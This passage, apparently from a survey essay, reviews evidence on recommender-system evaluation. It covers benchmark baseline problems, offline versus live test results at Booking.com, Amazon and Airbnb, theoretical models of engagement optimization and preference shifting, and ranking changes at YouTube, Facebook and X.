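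Rating prediction was no better, although it had a widely used benchmark, the ten-million-rating version of MovieLens. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) retested matrix factorization, which represents each user and each film as a list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the lists match. Other researchers had reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version. Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully and got 0.7633, marginally better than the best new method, at 0.7634. They reached 0.7485 by adding ideas from the Netflix Prize, such as using the time of a rating and the set of films a person had watched. This further gain of 0.015 was nearly as large as the 0.018 that new methods had reportedly gained between 2013 and 2017.

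Many of the papers had reported statistically significant differences. But these tests measure how much a score varies when someone repeats the same setup, so a badly configured baseline that scores poorly every time can still produce a significant difference. Rendle and colleagues allow that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning, so their reruns don't prove that the old methods are best.

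Rendle and colleagues consider the Netflix Prize a success by comparison. Contestants could win with any method that produced a low error, so they had a reason to keep improving old ones. Researchers rarely get a publication out of a better score for a familiar technique, so the waste came partly from the way academics earn credit. The contest's technical lessons also held up elsewhere, since the methods that did best on Netflix's data also did best on MovieLens.

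### Random and time-ordered tests

Random splits, which Zhu and colleagues also used, inflate scores because the training and test data come from the same hours. If an ad campaign starts on Thursday morning and proves unusually popular, the training data will already include some of the responses to it. A model in live use on Wednesday night would have been trained without any data on the campaign.

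Turksoy and Turkmen (2024), in *The Effects of Data Split Strategies on the Offline Experiments*, trained 12 neural click models on Criteo with both a random split and a time-ordered one, repeating each run three times. The best model, FinalMLP, scored an AUC of 0.8149 on the random split and 0.8060 on the time-ordered one. That drop is more than four times the gap between the best and worst models on the random split.

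The models' ranking also changed. A plain neural network lost to nine of the other 11 models on the random split, but only to FinalMLP when the test data came after the training period. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was weak, at 0.24 as published and about 0.30 when recalculated from the average AUCs. Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and some of the time-ordered scores varied a good deal between runs. The loss of accuracy over time is clearer. When Turksoy and Turkmen trained FinalMLP on the first half of the log, its AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.799 across four successive test periods.

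Zhu and colleagues defended random splits by arguing that they isolate a model's ability to combine fields, and that companies correct for changing click rates afterwards. This is reasonable for comparing mathematical techniques, but a deployed model always has to predict clicks that happen after its training data was collected.

### Offline gains and live results

Even a sound offline comparison may not predict what happens when a company deploys the model. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes about 150 models that the travel site Booking.com had put in front of customers. The company's machine-learning projects tended to deliver higher returns than its other successful projects, but improving an existing model's offline performance did not necessarily make it more valuable to the business.

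The researchers compared offline gains with changes in business results in randomized live trials for 23 classifiers and ranking models that Booking.com had tried to improve. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the paper, the correlation between offline gains and changes in the conversion rate (the share of visitors who book) was −0.1. If each of the 23 models contributes one point, a 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.44 to 0.26. This interval excludes a strong positive correlation but not a modest one.

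Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. A product may already have delivered nearly all the value it can. The old and new models may also make the same predictions for most customers, so switching models can affect only the rest. If predictions differ for 5% of visitors and the new model raises bookings among them by 2%, total bookings rise by 0.1%, which is hard to detect. A model may also optimize a bad proxy, such as clicks instead of bookings. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was looking at. Customers clicked, presumably to compare them, but having so many similar options reduced bookings.

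*Learning to Match* (2018), an earlier paper from the company, adds that many features need only a good-enough model. For example, a site might use a model to guess whether a traveller's dates are flexible and then show a calendar of cheaper days. Once the guess is usually right, the calendar's design probably matters more than another point of accuracy.

More recent tests at Booking.com found that sophisticated models can also lose their advantage. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes live experiments that compared production systems with simple alternatives. In most cases the simple version was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the production system by more than a margin fixed in advance. The production systems had beaten simple baselines when they were new, so the paper attributes the results to models that had gone stale without retraining.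 Comparisons on a fixed dataset can't show how long an architecture's lead will last.

Evidence from other companies is mixed, but offline accuracy usually failed to predict live results. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviewed published field tests and studies that evaluated the same recommenders both offline and with live users or survey participants. It cites eight studies in which the most accurate model offline achieved neither the best live results nor the best accuracy ratings from users, and three in which the offline results were predictive. Castells and Jannach later called the weak or missing correlation between offline results and results with users an open challenge for the field.

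The live measure can also mislead. Jannach and Jugovac describe a new recommender at Google News that raised the click rate on recommendations by about 30% among fairly active readers. The extra clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks did not rise. At another news site, a better algorithm increased the click rate by 35%, while moving and resizing the recommendation box increased it by 100%. In a mobile game store, neither views nor downloads reliably predicted sales.

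### A case where offline scores worked

The best evidence on the other side comes from Amazon. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of product-search models in live tests covering billions of searches. They used interleaving, which merges the results of two models into one list, so that each customer's purchases show which model ranked the better products. They then scored the same models offline, on about two million logged searches, to see how often the offline winner had also won the live test.

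The best offline measures picked the live winner in 94% of all pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference, while guessing would be right half the time. This comparison is larger and more direct than the others described here, and it shows that offline scores can predict live results very well.

The choice of label greatly affected agreement with the live test. The successful measures used labels based on which products customers bought after a search. When the researchers instead labelled each product with its estimated probability of purchase, corrected for its position on the page, agreement on the 101 clear pairs fell to between 66% and 78%. Changing the formula while keeping the purchase labels made little difference. At a cutoff of ten products, an average that ignored position agreed with the live test on 92% to 93% of all pairs, compared with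 94% for nDCG.

Amazon also had advantages that users of public data lack. Its offline label and its live measure both counted purchases, and it replayed searches soon after customers had made them. Public click logs are old, often split at random, and have no record of sales. The Amazon study tested whether offline results predicted which model would win, whereas Booking.com's correlation concerned how much live improvement went with a given offline gain. Neither study measured whether customers were happy with what they bought.

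### Whether an AUC gain of 0.001 matters

Even tiny improvements can matter to large companies. Zhu and colleagues, citing work at Google, Microsoft and Huawei, write that an AUC gain of 0.001 is generally considered practically significant for a service with many users. A gain of that size means the model puts one more pair in every thousand in the right order, and a company that serves billions of ads could plausibly earn a lot from that.

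Small gains are also hard to detect in a live test, so a null result is weak evidence that there was no gain. With a click rate of 2%, a test needs about 31 million impressions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a relative increase of 0.5%, even if every impression is independent. Some offline improvements that appeared worthless in live tests may have had small benefits that the tests missed.

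But most of the recent gains published on Criteo are too small to count under the 0.001 rule. In the setting shown in the table, nine of the 24 retuned models finished within 0.001 of the best, including the plain network from 2016. On Avazu, ONN led the next model by 0.0039, so the choice of model mattered there by the same rule. The errors in ordinary benchmark practice are also larger than 0.001. Retuning AutoInt+ on Criteo improved its result by 0.0042, and switching FinalMLP from a random to a time-ordered test worsened its result by 0.0088. An improvement of 0.001 may be valuable inside a company that holds its data and tuning constant, but in a paper it is weak evidence that a model is better.

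A rise in AUC doesn't necessarily change which ads people see. AUC pools impressions from all users and pages, so a model can raise it by learning that people click more on one website than on another, which doesn't help decide which ad to show a particular visitor. Researchers can instead calculate AUC within each user's impressions, but Zhu and colleagues couldn't because neither log identifies users. Knowing which websites attract clicks can still help an advertiser decide how much to bid, so such a gain may be worth money even if the ads stay the same.

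*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that Airbnb's first neural network for ranking search results made no difference to bookings. It used the same inputs and objective as the decision-tree model it replaced. Later versions improved both the offline score and bookings, and the company counted the project among its most successful uses of machine learning. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports that Airbnb regarded a 0.3% offline gain as a promising sign of a detectable rise in bookings. Making the existing network 50% larger produced an offline gain of only 0.05% to 0.1%, well below that threshold.

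### Whether the target outlasted the models

These results partly support the claim that the benchmarks' lasting lesson was the choice of target. Field-specific designs for combining inputs, the subject of many papers after 2016, made little difference on Criteo when the models were equally tuned. But the switch to neural networks and the methods that came out of the Netflix Prize were also lasting technical lessons.

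The reruns offer a hint that researchers came to take clicks for granted as the target, which the models' poor transfer does not show by itself. Zhu and colleagues changed the preprocessing, code and tuning but still scored every model on clicks. Turksoy and Turkmen argued for more realistic tests but changed only the order of the data. These were some of the field's most careful critics, and their complaint was that researchers measured click prediction badly. However, anyone checking a published result has to keep its label, so the reruns are weaker evidence of habit than a new project that chose clicks freely.

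Companies that sell things behaved differently. Amazon scored its search models on purchases, and Airbnb counted only bookings that guests didn't cancel. Both had enormous numbers of clicks but chose a label closer to their income. This fits the rival explanation, that firms optimize whatever makes money, better than the idea that engineers used clicks for every task because the benchmarks did. It doesn't show what happens at companies whose income depends on attention, where clicks and viewing time are close to revenue.

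Booking.com's experience also suggests that a fixed label can rule out useful improvements. Bernardi and colleagues report that some of their most powerful improvements came from changing the problem rather than the model. In one case they stopped inferring travellers' preferences from clicks and analysed the text of guests' reviews instead. A contestant working on the Criteo log could not have gained from such a change, because entries were scored only on how well they predicted clicks.

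## Mathematical models of optimizing for engagement

Better click prediction helps users only if the things they click on are good for them. Theorists have tried to work out when that holds, and a small example illustrates most of the problem. Suppose a site has one free slot and two articles that could fill it. The value column below shows how many points a reader would give each article the next day, with an unopened article worth 0.

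| Article | Click probability | Value if read | Expected value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quiz | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Guide to tenants' rights | 0.06 | 5 | 0.30 |

A site that ranks by clicks shows the quiz, and its readers get a third of the expected value the guide would have given them. If we change the value of the quiz from 1 to 4, its expected value rises to 0.40, and ranking by clicks and ranking by expected value both favor the quiz. The click log is the same in both cases, so the site can't use a more accurate click model to find out which case it is in. The quiz gets 1.67 times as many clicks as the guide, so ranking by clicks picks the better item as long as the guide is less than 1.67 times as valuable per click.

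Ranking by value alone can also fail. An essay on land law might be worth 10 points to anyone who reads it, but if one visitor in 200 opens it, its expected value is 0.05, half that of the original quiz.

### Users who can't stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only what they do. The paper compares users to party guests who finish a bowl of crisps and hope the host won't refill it. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's judgement counts as what the user wants.

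The user goes through a stream of posts or videos, and three properties of the content determine what happens:

- its value, v, which the reflective self compares with W, the value of spending the time elsewhere
- its span, q, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- its "moreishness", p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave.

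A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the reflective self gets nothing more from the content, but the user stays for as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. So

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

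expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self can foresee all this, and avoids the platform if the expected utility is negative. Here are the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, as the platform makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

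Sessions nearly triple in length before the user abruptly quits. They are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.91, and at that value the user gets nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

Other changes to the content lengthen sessions and make users better off. Starting from the first row of the table, the platform could double the session to 10 items by raising the span to 0.9, which doubles utility to 20. It could also reach 10 items by raising moreishness to 0.83, which halves utility to 5. The platform can't tell these cases apart from session length alone. Moreishness isn't always bad, because suspense can both hook people and make a story better. If v rises by the same amount as p in the example, utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5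 when p is 0.55, then falls.

According to one of their theorems, the most engaging content can differ from the best content only by being more moreish or by having a longer span and a lower value, like a series of instructional videos that takes an hour to explain what one short video could. According to a second theorem, maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.1, all values lie within 0.1 of 3 and the best content produces five-item sessions, the user loses at most 1.34 out of a possible utility of roughly 10.

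These results matter for the rival explanation because the platform in the model has no profit motive. Users can end up worse off simply because a well-meaning company takes long sessions as a sign of satisfaction. But the model doesn't explain why a company would do so, so it can't show whether this interpretation came from public datasets.

The results depend on the assumption that people consume things they would rather not, and there is some evidence for it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites research on Quickflix, a film rental service, which found that customers' queues differed from the order in which they watched the films. This doesn't establish how moreish any particular feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and assumed users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them.

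Based on these models, a platform could check whether engagement is a safe target by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. A few thousand answers might be enough. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with p at 0.83, they would say five items, but the log would record ten.

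Users might try to correct the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but gets carried away by livelier tracks. Suppose lively music keeps this person listening for ten tracks on average and calm music for four. If they always accept calm music, they must reject lively music more than 60% of the time before an algorithm that maximizes listening will favour calm music. People who find lively music hardest to resist must reject it most often.

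### What people would do instead

Whether a tempting recommendation does harm also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Anwar and colleagues give each option an enrichment value, which is what the user gets from it, and a temptation value. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose the weights are 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
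|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5.00 |
| Online gambling | −4 | 7 | 4.25 |
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 0 | 2.25 |

If the alternative is gambling, the user will ignore a recommendation for the documentary and gamble. Recommending the cat video leaves them better off, because they will watch it instead of gambling. If the alternative is studying, the cat video leaves them 7 points worse off, so it is best to recommend nothing.

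In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings when off-platform alternatives were worse on average. When the alternatives were better, both methods mostly harmed users by keeping them from those alternatives. A third method, which estimated how good the alternatives were, served users best in both settings.

Anwar and colleagues also tested their method on MovieLens. Because MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, they had to simulate the clicks. They also assumed that ratings measure enrichment and aren't affected by temptation. The test used real films and ratings, but it did not check whether people choose the way the model assumes.

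### Popular and niche items

Engagement can also be a poor target when users always choose what is best for them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), a platform shows a user two items at a time, and the user picks one or does something else. All users get moderate value from popular items, while a small share love niche items and the rest mildly dislike them. The platform doesn't know which users love the niche items.

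Let the popular type have a value of 1 and the outside option 0, and let one user in a thousand be a fan. The model sets the average value of niche items at zero, so they are worth 999 to the fan and −1 to everyone else. A random amount, different for each item and occasion, is added to every value. For two items with values a and b, the standard formulas for this kind of choice are

chance of engagement = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

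expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ).

| Items shown | Chance of engagement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular, any user | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche, most users | 0.755 | 1.41 |
| One popular and one niche, a fan | almost 1 | 999 |

A fan who discovers niche items gains about 997 points per visit, but the platform gets less than one extra click every six visits. It also loses clicks from most other users while it looks for fans. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximizes engagement by always showing everyone popular items.

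They propose a policy that starts by showing one item of each type and drops the niche type once a user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. Detecting this rarely takes long, because a user who isn't a fan picks the niche item only 9% of the time, while a fan almost always does. Showing the niche item does little harm in the meantime because the popular item is still available. The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each round relative to the one before, so a higher number means a more patient platform.

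| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As the platform becomes more patient, the policy's engagement approaches the highest possible level, and the utility it provides approaches what a platform could provide if it knew from the start who the fans were.

The large gain in utility depends heavily on how much fans are assumed to enjoy niche items. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 users end up slightly worse off because they sat through recommendations they didn't want. Average utility still rises by half because the remaining user gains an enormous amount. Assuming such a large gain also makes fans easy to identify, since they almost never skip a niche item, whereas a real jazz lover might ignore the first jazz album they are offered.

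The conflict with engagement also requires fans to be rare. If they make up more than about 0.6% of users, the formulas imply that a patient company, with a discount factor of 0.99, would search for them even if it cared only about clicks, because each fan it finds clicks more for years.

Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform knew none of these values and the appeal of niche items varied more smoothly. The conflict reappeared when that appeal was concentrated in few enough people. They used no data from real users and left out boredom, changing tastes and multiple niches. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a uniform bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

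### Inferring value from several signals

Platforms record many kinds of behaviour, and some are better evidence of value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt developed a way to estimate from Twitter's data how likely a user is to value an item, given everything the user did with it. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences clicks, replies, likes and other behaviour. Because this variable can't be observed, they needed an "anchor", a signal whose relationship to value they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications and assumed that people never press it on something they value.

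A simplified example shows how an anchor helps interpret the other signals. Assume that half of all notifications are valuable, and that whether people press "See less often" depends only on value. The notifications that get a "See less often" are then a fair sample of the worthless ones. Suppose users reply to 2% of all notifications but to only 0.4% of those they mark "See less often". Worthless notifications with a reply make up 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.2% of all notifications, which is a tenth of all replies. A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification.

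This reasoning fails for clicks because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. If users click on 20% of all notifications but 30% of the rejected ones, the same calculation implies that three-quarters of clicks go to worthless notifications. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when an early version of their model put the chance that a clicked notification had value at 0.316, below the 0.5 they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. The estimate rose to 0.652 when they let clicking or opening a notification affect the chance of pressing the button.

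The final model, fitted to three days of notifications covering millions of users, gave these estimates:

| Behaviour | Estimated chance that the user valued the item |
|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0 |
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0.652 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.932 |
| Liked, retweeted, quoted, or lingered over 20 seconds | 0.949 to 1 |

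The model also captured combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. The estimate was 0.906 when someone opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but only 0.641 when they clicked in the notifications tab, presumably because they were already using the app. In the model, replies were slightly weaker evidence of value than retweets, whereas Twitter's 2023 ranking formula for its main feed weighted replies many times more heavily than retweets.

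Besides the anchor, the estimates depend on assumptions about how many notifications were valuable. To work out how often people click on worthless notifications, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They assumed that none of the random ones were valuable and that half of the chosen ones were, so any extra clicks on the chosen notifications count as a sign of value. But if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, some of those extra clicks would reflect that rather than value. They acknowledge this problem and call the step a heuristic to use with care.

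Milli and coauthors checked the model mainly by judging whether its estimates looked sensible, for example whether a like counted for more than a click. This is a weak test, since they had already rejected two versions whose estimates did not look sensible. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers. Milli later took part in an audit of Twitter's feed that asked users about posts directly. They rejected the like as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, so even deliberate feedback can mean something other than approval.

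### Models trained on clicks they caused

All these models treat the data as a record of what users do, but a recommender's own choices shape that record. Suppose two articles are equally good, and 10% of the people who notice either one click on it. 80% of visitors notice the top slot and 40% notice the second. Whichever article starts on top will get 80 clicks per thousand visitors, and the other will get 40. A model retrained on these clicks without a correction for position will rate that top article as twice as good and keep it on top.

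Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose a little and then returned to the ideal level. Retraining it at every step made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, without increasing utility. Users who lost the most utility tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

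The simulation kept tastes fixed, so any excess similarity had to come from the recommender. Real tastes change, which makes it harder to tell whether a recommender has made people more alike.

Simulations built on real data have produced less consistent results. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used Amazon purchase histories and reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by the same group, added music listening data and tracked variety over time. People who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But at any fixed rate of following recommendations, each person's variety fell over time with every recommender tested.

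How often the simulated shoppers followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety but had little effect on the decline. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the shoppers were simulated, since 40% of the options they considered without a recommendation were things they had bought before. The real histories set the starting point, but all the later choices were simulated.

### Recommendations that change what people want

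In the popular-and-niche model, a platform that plans ahead can serve fans with almost no loss of engagement. That result depends on tastes staying fixed. If recommendations can change tastes, a platform that plans ahead has a reason to change them.

For example, suppose a woodworking enthusiast would click on two woodworking videos a day, because the platform has few good ones, or one political video a day. A fan of political arguments clicks on six political videos a day. A system that maximizes today's clicks would show the enthusiast woodworking videos, which yields 730 clicks over a year. If 60 days of political videos would turn the enthusiast into a fan of political arguments, showing political videos all year would yield 60 + 305 × 6 = 1,890 clicks. A system that maximizes clicks over the year would therefore show the political videos if it could find this strategy, even though nobody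 had instructed it to change anyone's interests.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive in a simulation. People's interests also change for good reasons, so the researchers used the way preferences would drift under random recommendations as a standard for judging changes in taste. They scored each system by how engaging its choices would be to someone whose tastes had drifted that way. The system trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice system also shifted preferences, though less, and scored 40% worse than a system penalized for shifting them. Part of the penalized system's advantage comes from the penalty using the same standard as the score.

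The size of these effects depends on the rule for how tastes respond to what people see, which Carroll and colleagues took from earlier theoretical work. They showed that a model trained on past interactions could predict the simulated shifts almost as well as one that was given the rule. A company could try the same with its own logs before launching a new recommender. Logs don't record preferences, though, so the method also requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect them. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and Stray and colleagues listed the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

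## Company records and experiments run with the platforms

A platform can ask its users whether longer sessions leave them better off. The large companies survey their users, run experiments on huge numbers of people, and keep some users on older versions of a feed for years. They publish little of this, so outsiders know about it from company blog posts, released code, documents that employees leaked or lawyers obtained, and a few academic collaborations.

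A leaked memo is good evidence of what staff measured, believed or proposed. But even if staff wrote that the most widely seen posts were unpleasant, the ranking may not have made anyone's feed more unpleasant. A randomized trial can show whether it did, though only for the outcomes measured and the months the trial ran.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence of both kinds after a one-day workshop. Its 18 participants came mostly from seven large platforms and three universities. "Maximizing engagement", they point out, can refer to decisions at four levels:

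| Level | How the company uses the measure | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judges the whole business or a team | Daily users, revenue, views of posts that break the rules |
| Team goal | Compares users who have the new features with a group that doesn't, over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users or posts seen |
| Launch decision | Tests one change for a week or two | Change in clicks or posts seen |
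| Ranking formula | Orders the posts in a feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A company could rank posts by predicted clicks, launch a change because it led people to see more posts, and judge the year by its number of daily users. Cunningham and colleagues class daily users as a measure of retention, meaning that people choose to come back, and distinguish it from reactions to single posts.

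### YouTube from clicks to surveys

When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, its homepage ranked videos by overall popularity, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Personalized recommendations came later. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube described how it came to distrust clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find that each video was just a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that counts clicks would treat every one of those videos as a success, even though none showed the highlights the viewer wanted.

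YouTube's engineers had already tried a partial remedy, which Jannach and Jugovac call the "long" click-through rate. It counted a click only if the user watched a certain fraction of the video. In 2012 the company added watch time to its recommender, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run. The company hasn't published the supporting data, so the episode is better evidence of how it made the decision than of how much viewers gained.

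YouTube gave up a fifth of its views two years before Criteo released its contest log, so it was not following a benchmark dataset. The company was also willing to question clicks as a measure. Watch time suits a business that sells advertising, which fits the rival explanation.

Watch time has the weakness Kleinberg and colleagues analysed, since people also watch things they'd rather not. YouTube's post gives an example from its author's own life, staying up late with random videos when learning a language would have been a better use of the time. The company therefore measures "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. If someone watches 40 minutes of pranks and gives them two stars, then gives five stars to a 20-minute repair tutorial, the watch time is 60 minutes but the valued watch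 time is 20.

Few viewers answer these surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, and it checks the predictions against survey answers held out of training. YouTube's help page now gives the system two goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. Search Engine Journal quotes the company's Beaupré as saying that YouTube tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. In these statements, YouTube doesn't disclose how much weight it gives a predicted survey answer relative to a predicted click or minute of viewing. A star rating given soon after a video also can't capture regret that a viewer feels later.

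### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, such as conversations in a post's comments. The idea was that talking to other people is better for users than scrolling passively. But people also comment on posts that annoy them.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. In 2019, Facebook staff found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's scoring system. In 2020, they compared posts' reach with users' survey answers. Among the most widely seen 1% or 2% of posts, the share that users judged "bad for the world" was higher than average, and the share they judged "good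 for the world" was lower.

Content suppliers had also adapted to the ranking. A 2019 analysis found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted high engagement. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the operators could raise their engagement without adding anything their readers valued.

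The correlations in these documents don't show what the 2018 change did, but Facebook's experiments do to a degree. The company withheld MSI ranking from a random group of users and compared them with everyone else. In 2018 the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In later tests with large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance and on whether it showed important people were either not statistically significant or barely significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

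The change may still have done harm that the experiment could not detect. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because they attract comments, it publishes them to everyone, including people whose feeds still use the old ranking. Comparing the two groups therefore misses that part of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues mention this limitation and note that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking changes.

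By 2021, Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop also reported ranking political and health content differently from other content.

### The weights X has published

The ranking formula that Twitter released in 2023 gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because it lets people improve their feed by marking what they don't want. X published newer code in early 2026, but researchers thought it did little to explain how the service worked, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

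A fuller release came on 13 August 2026. It included the weights X was using in live ranking, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). X has kept adjusting them. The newest figures, from early December, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who read the code with the help of an AI model. The 2023 figures in the table come from PostEverywhere, a software vendor, which attributes them to Twitter's own documentation.

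| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 if the two users follow each other |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
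| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 weight for a reply is 13.5 times the weight for a repost. The reading quoted in the first section gives twice that ratio. Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

The first section compared a pleasant post (a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply) with an argumentative one (4%, 1% and 2%). With a reply weight of 13.5, the argumentative post still scores higher, at 0.30 to 0.147. With the August 2026 weights, both score exactly 0.13. If the reader also has a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested" on the pleasant post and a 0.3% chance on the argumentative one, the pleasant post scores higher, at 0.087 to almost zero.

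The weights apply to predicted probabilities, so a weight alone doesn't show how much an action affects a post's score. After the August release, people misread the weights and calculated that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). X added a note the next day explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. It therefore needs a large weight to have any effect. The same applies to copied links. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, concludes that the algorithm is mainly focused on driving shares. But if a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link only 0.01.

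Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" rose by 29% and the weight of a like rose by 42%, while the weights of follows and direct messages stayed the same. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, but grew relative to follows and direct messages, so the changes look like only a partial move towards what users say they want.

X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. The company says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this is in force because one of the switches isn't in the public code. The labels suggest that X had the same problem as Facebook had with copied posts, where people learn to produce the rewarded behaviour directly.

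After computing the scores, X adjusts them. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author. These steps trade some predicted engagement for variety. The code doesn't include X's reasons for choosing any of its weights, and the weights alone aren't enough to determine how a feed affects its readers. Researchers have studied those effects without X's help, including in an experiment described by Nature Asia (2026).

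### Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones

Several platforms have tested what happens when they withdraw engagement ranking and show posts roughly in order of time. Cunningham and colleagues give these results:

| Trial | Length | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent fell 3% and was still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell 20% |
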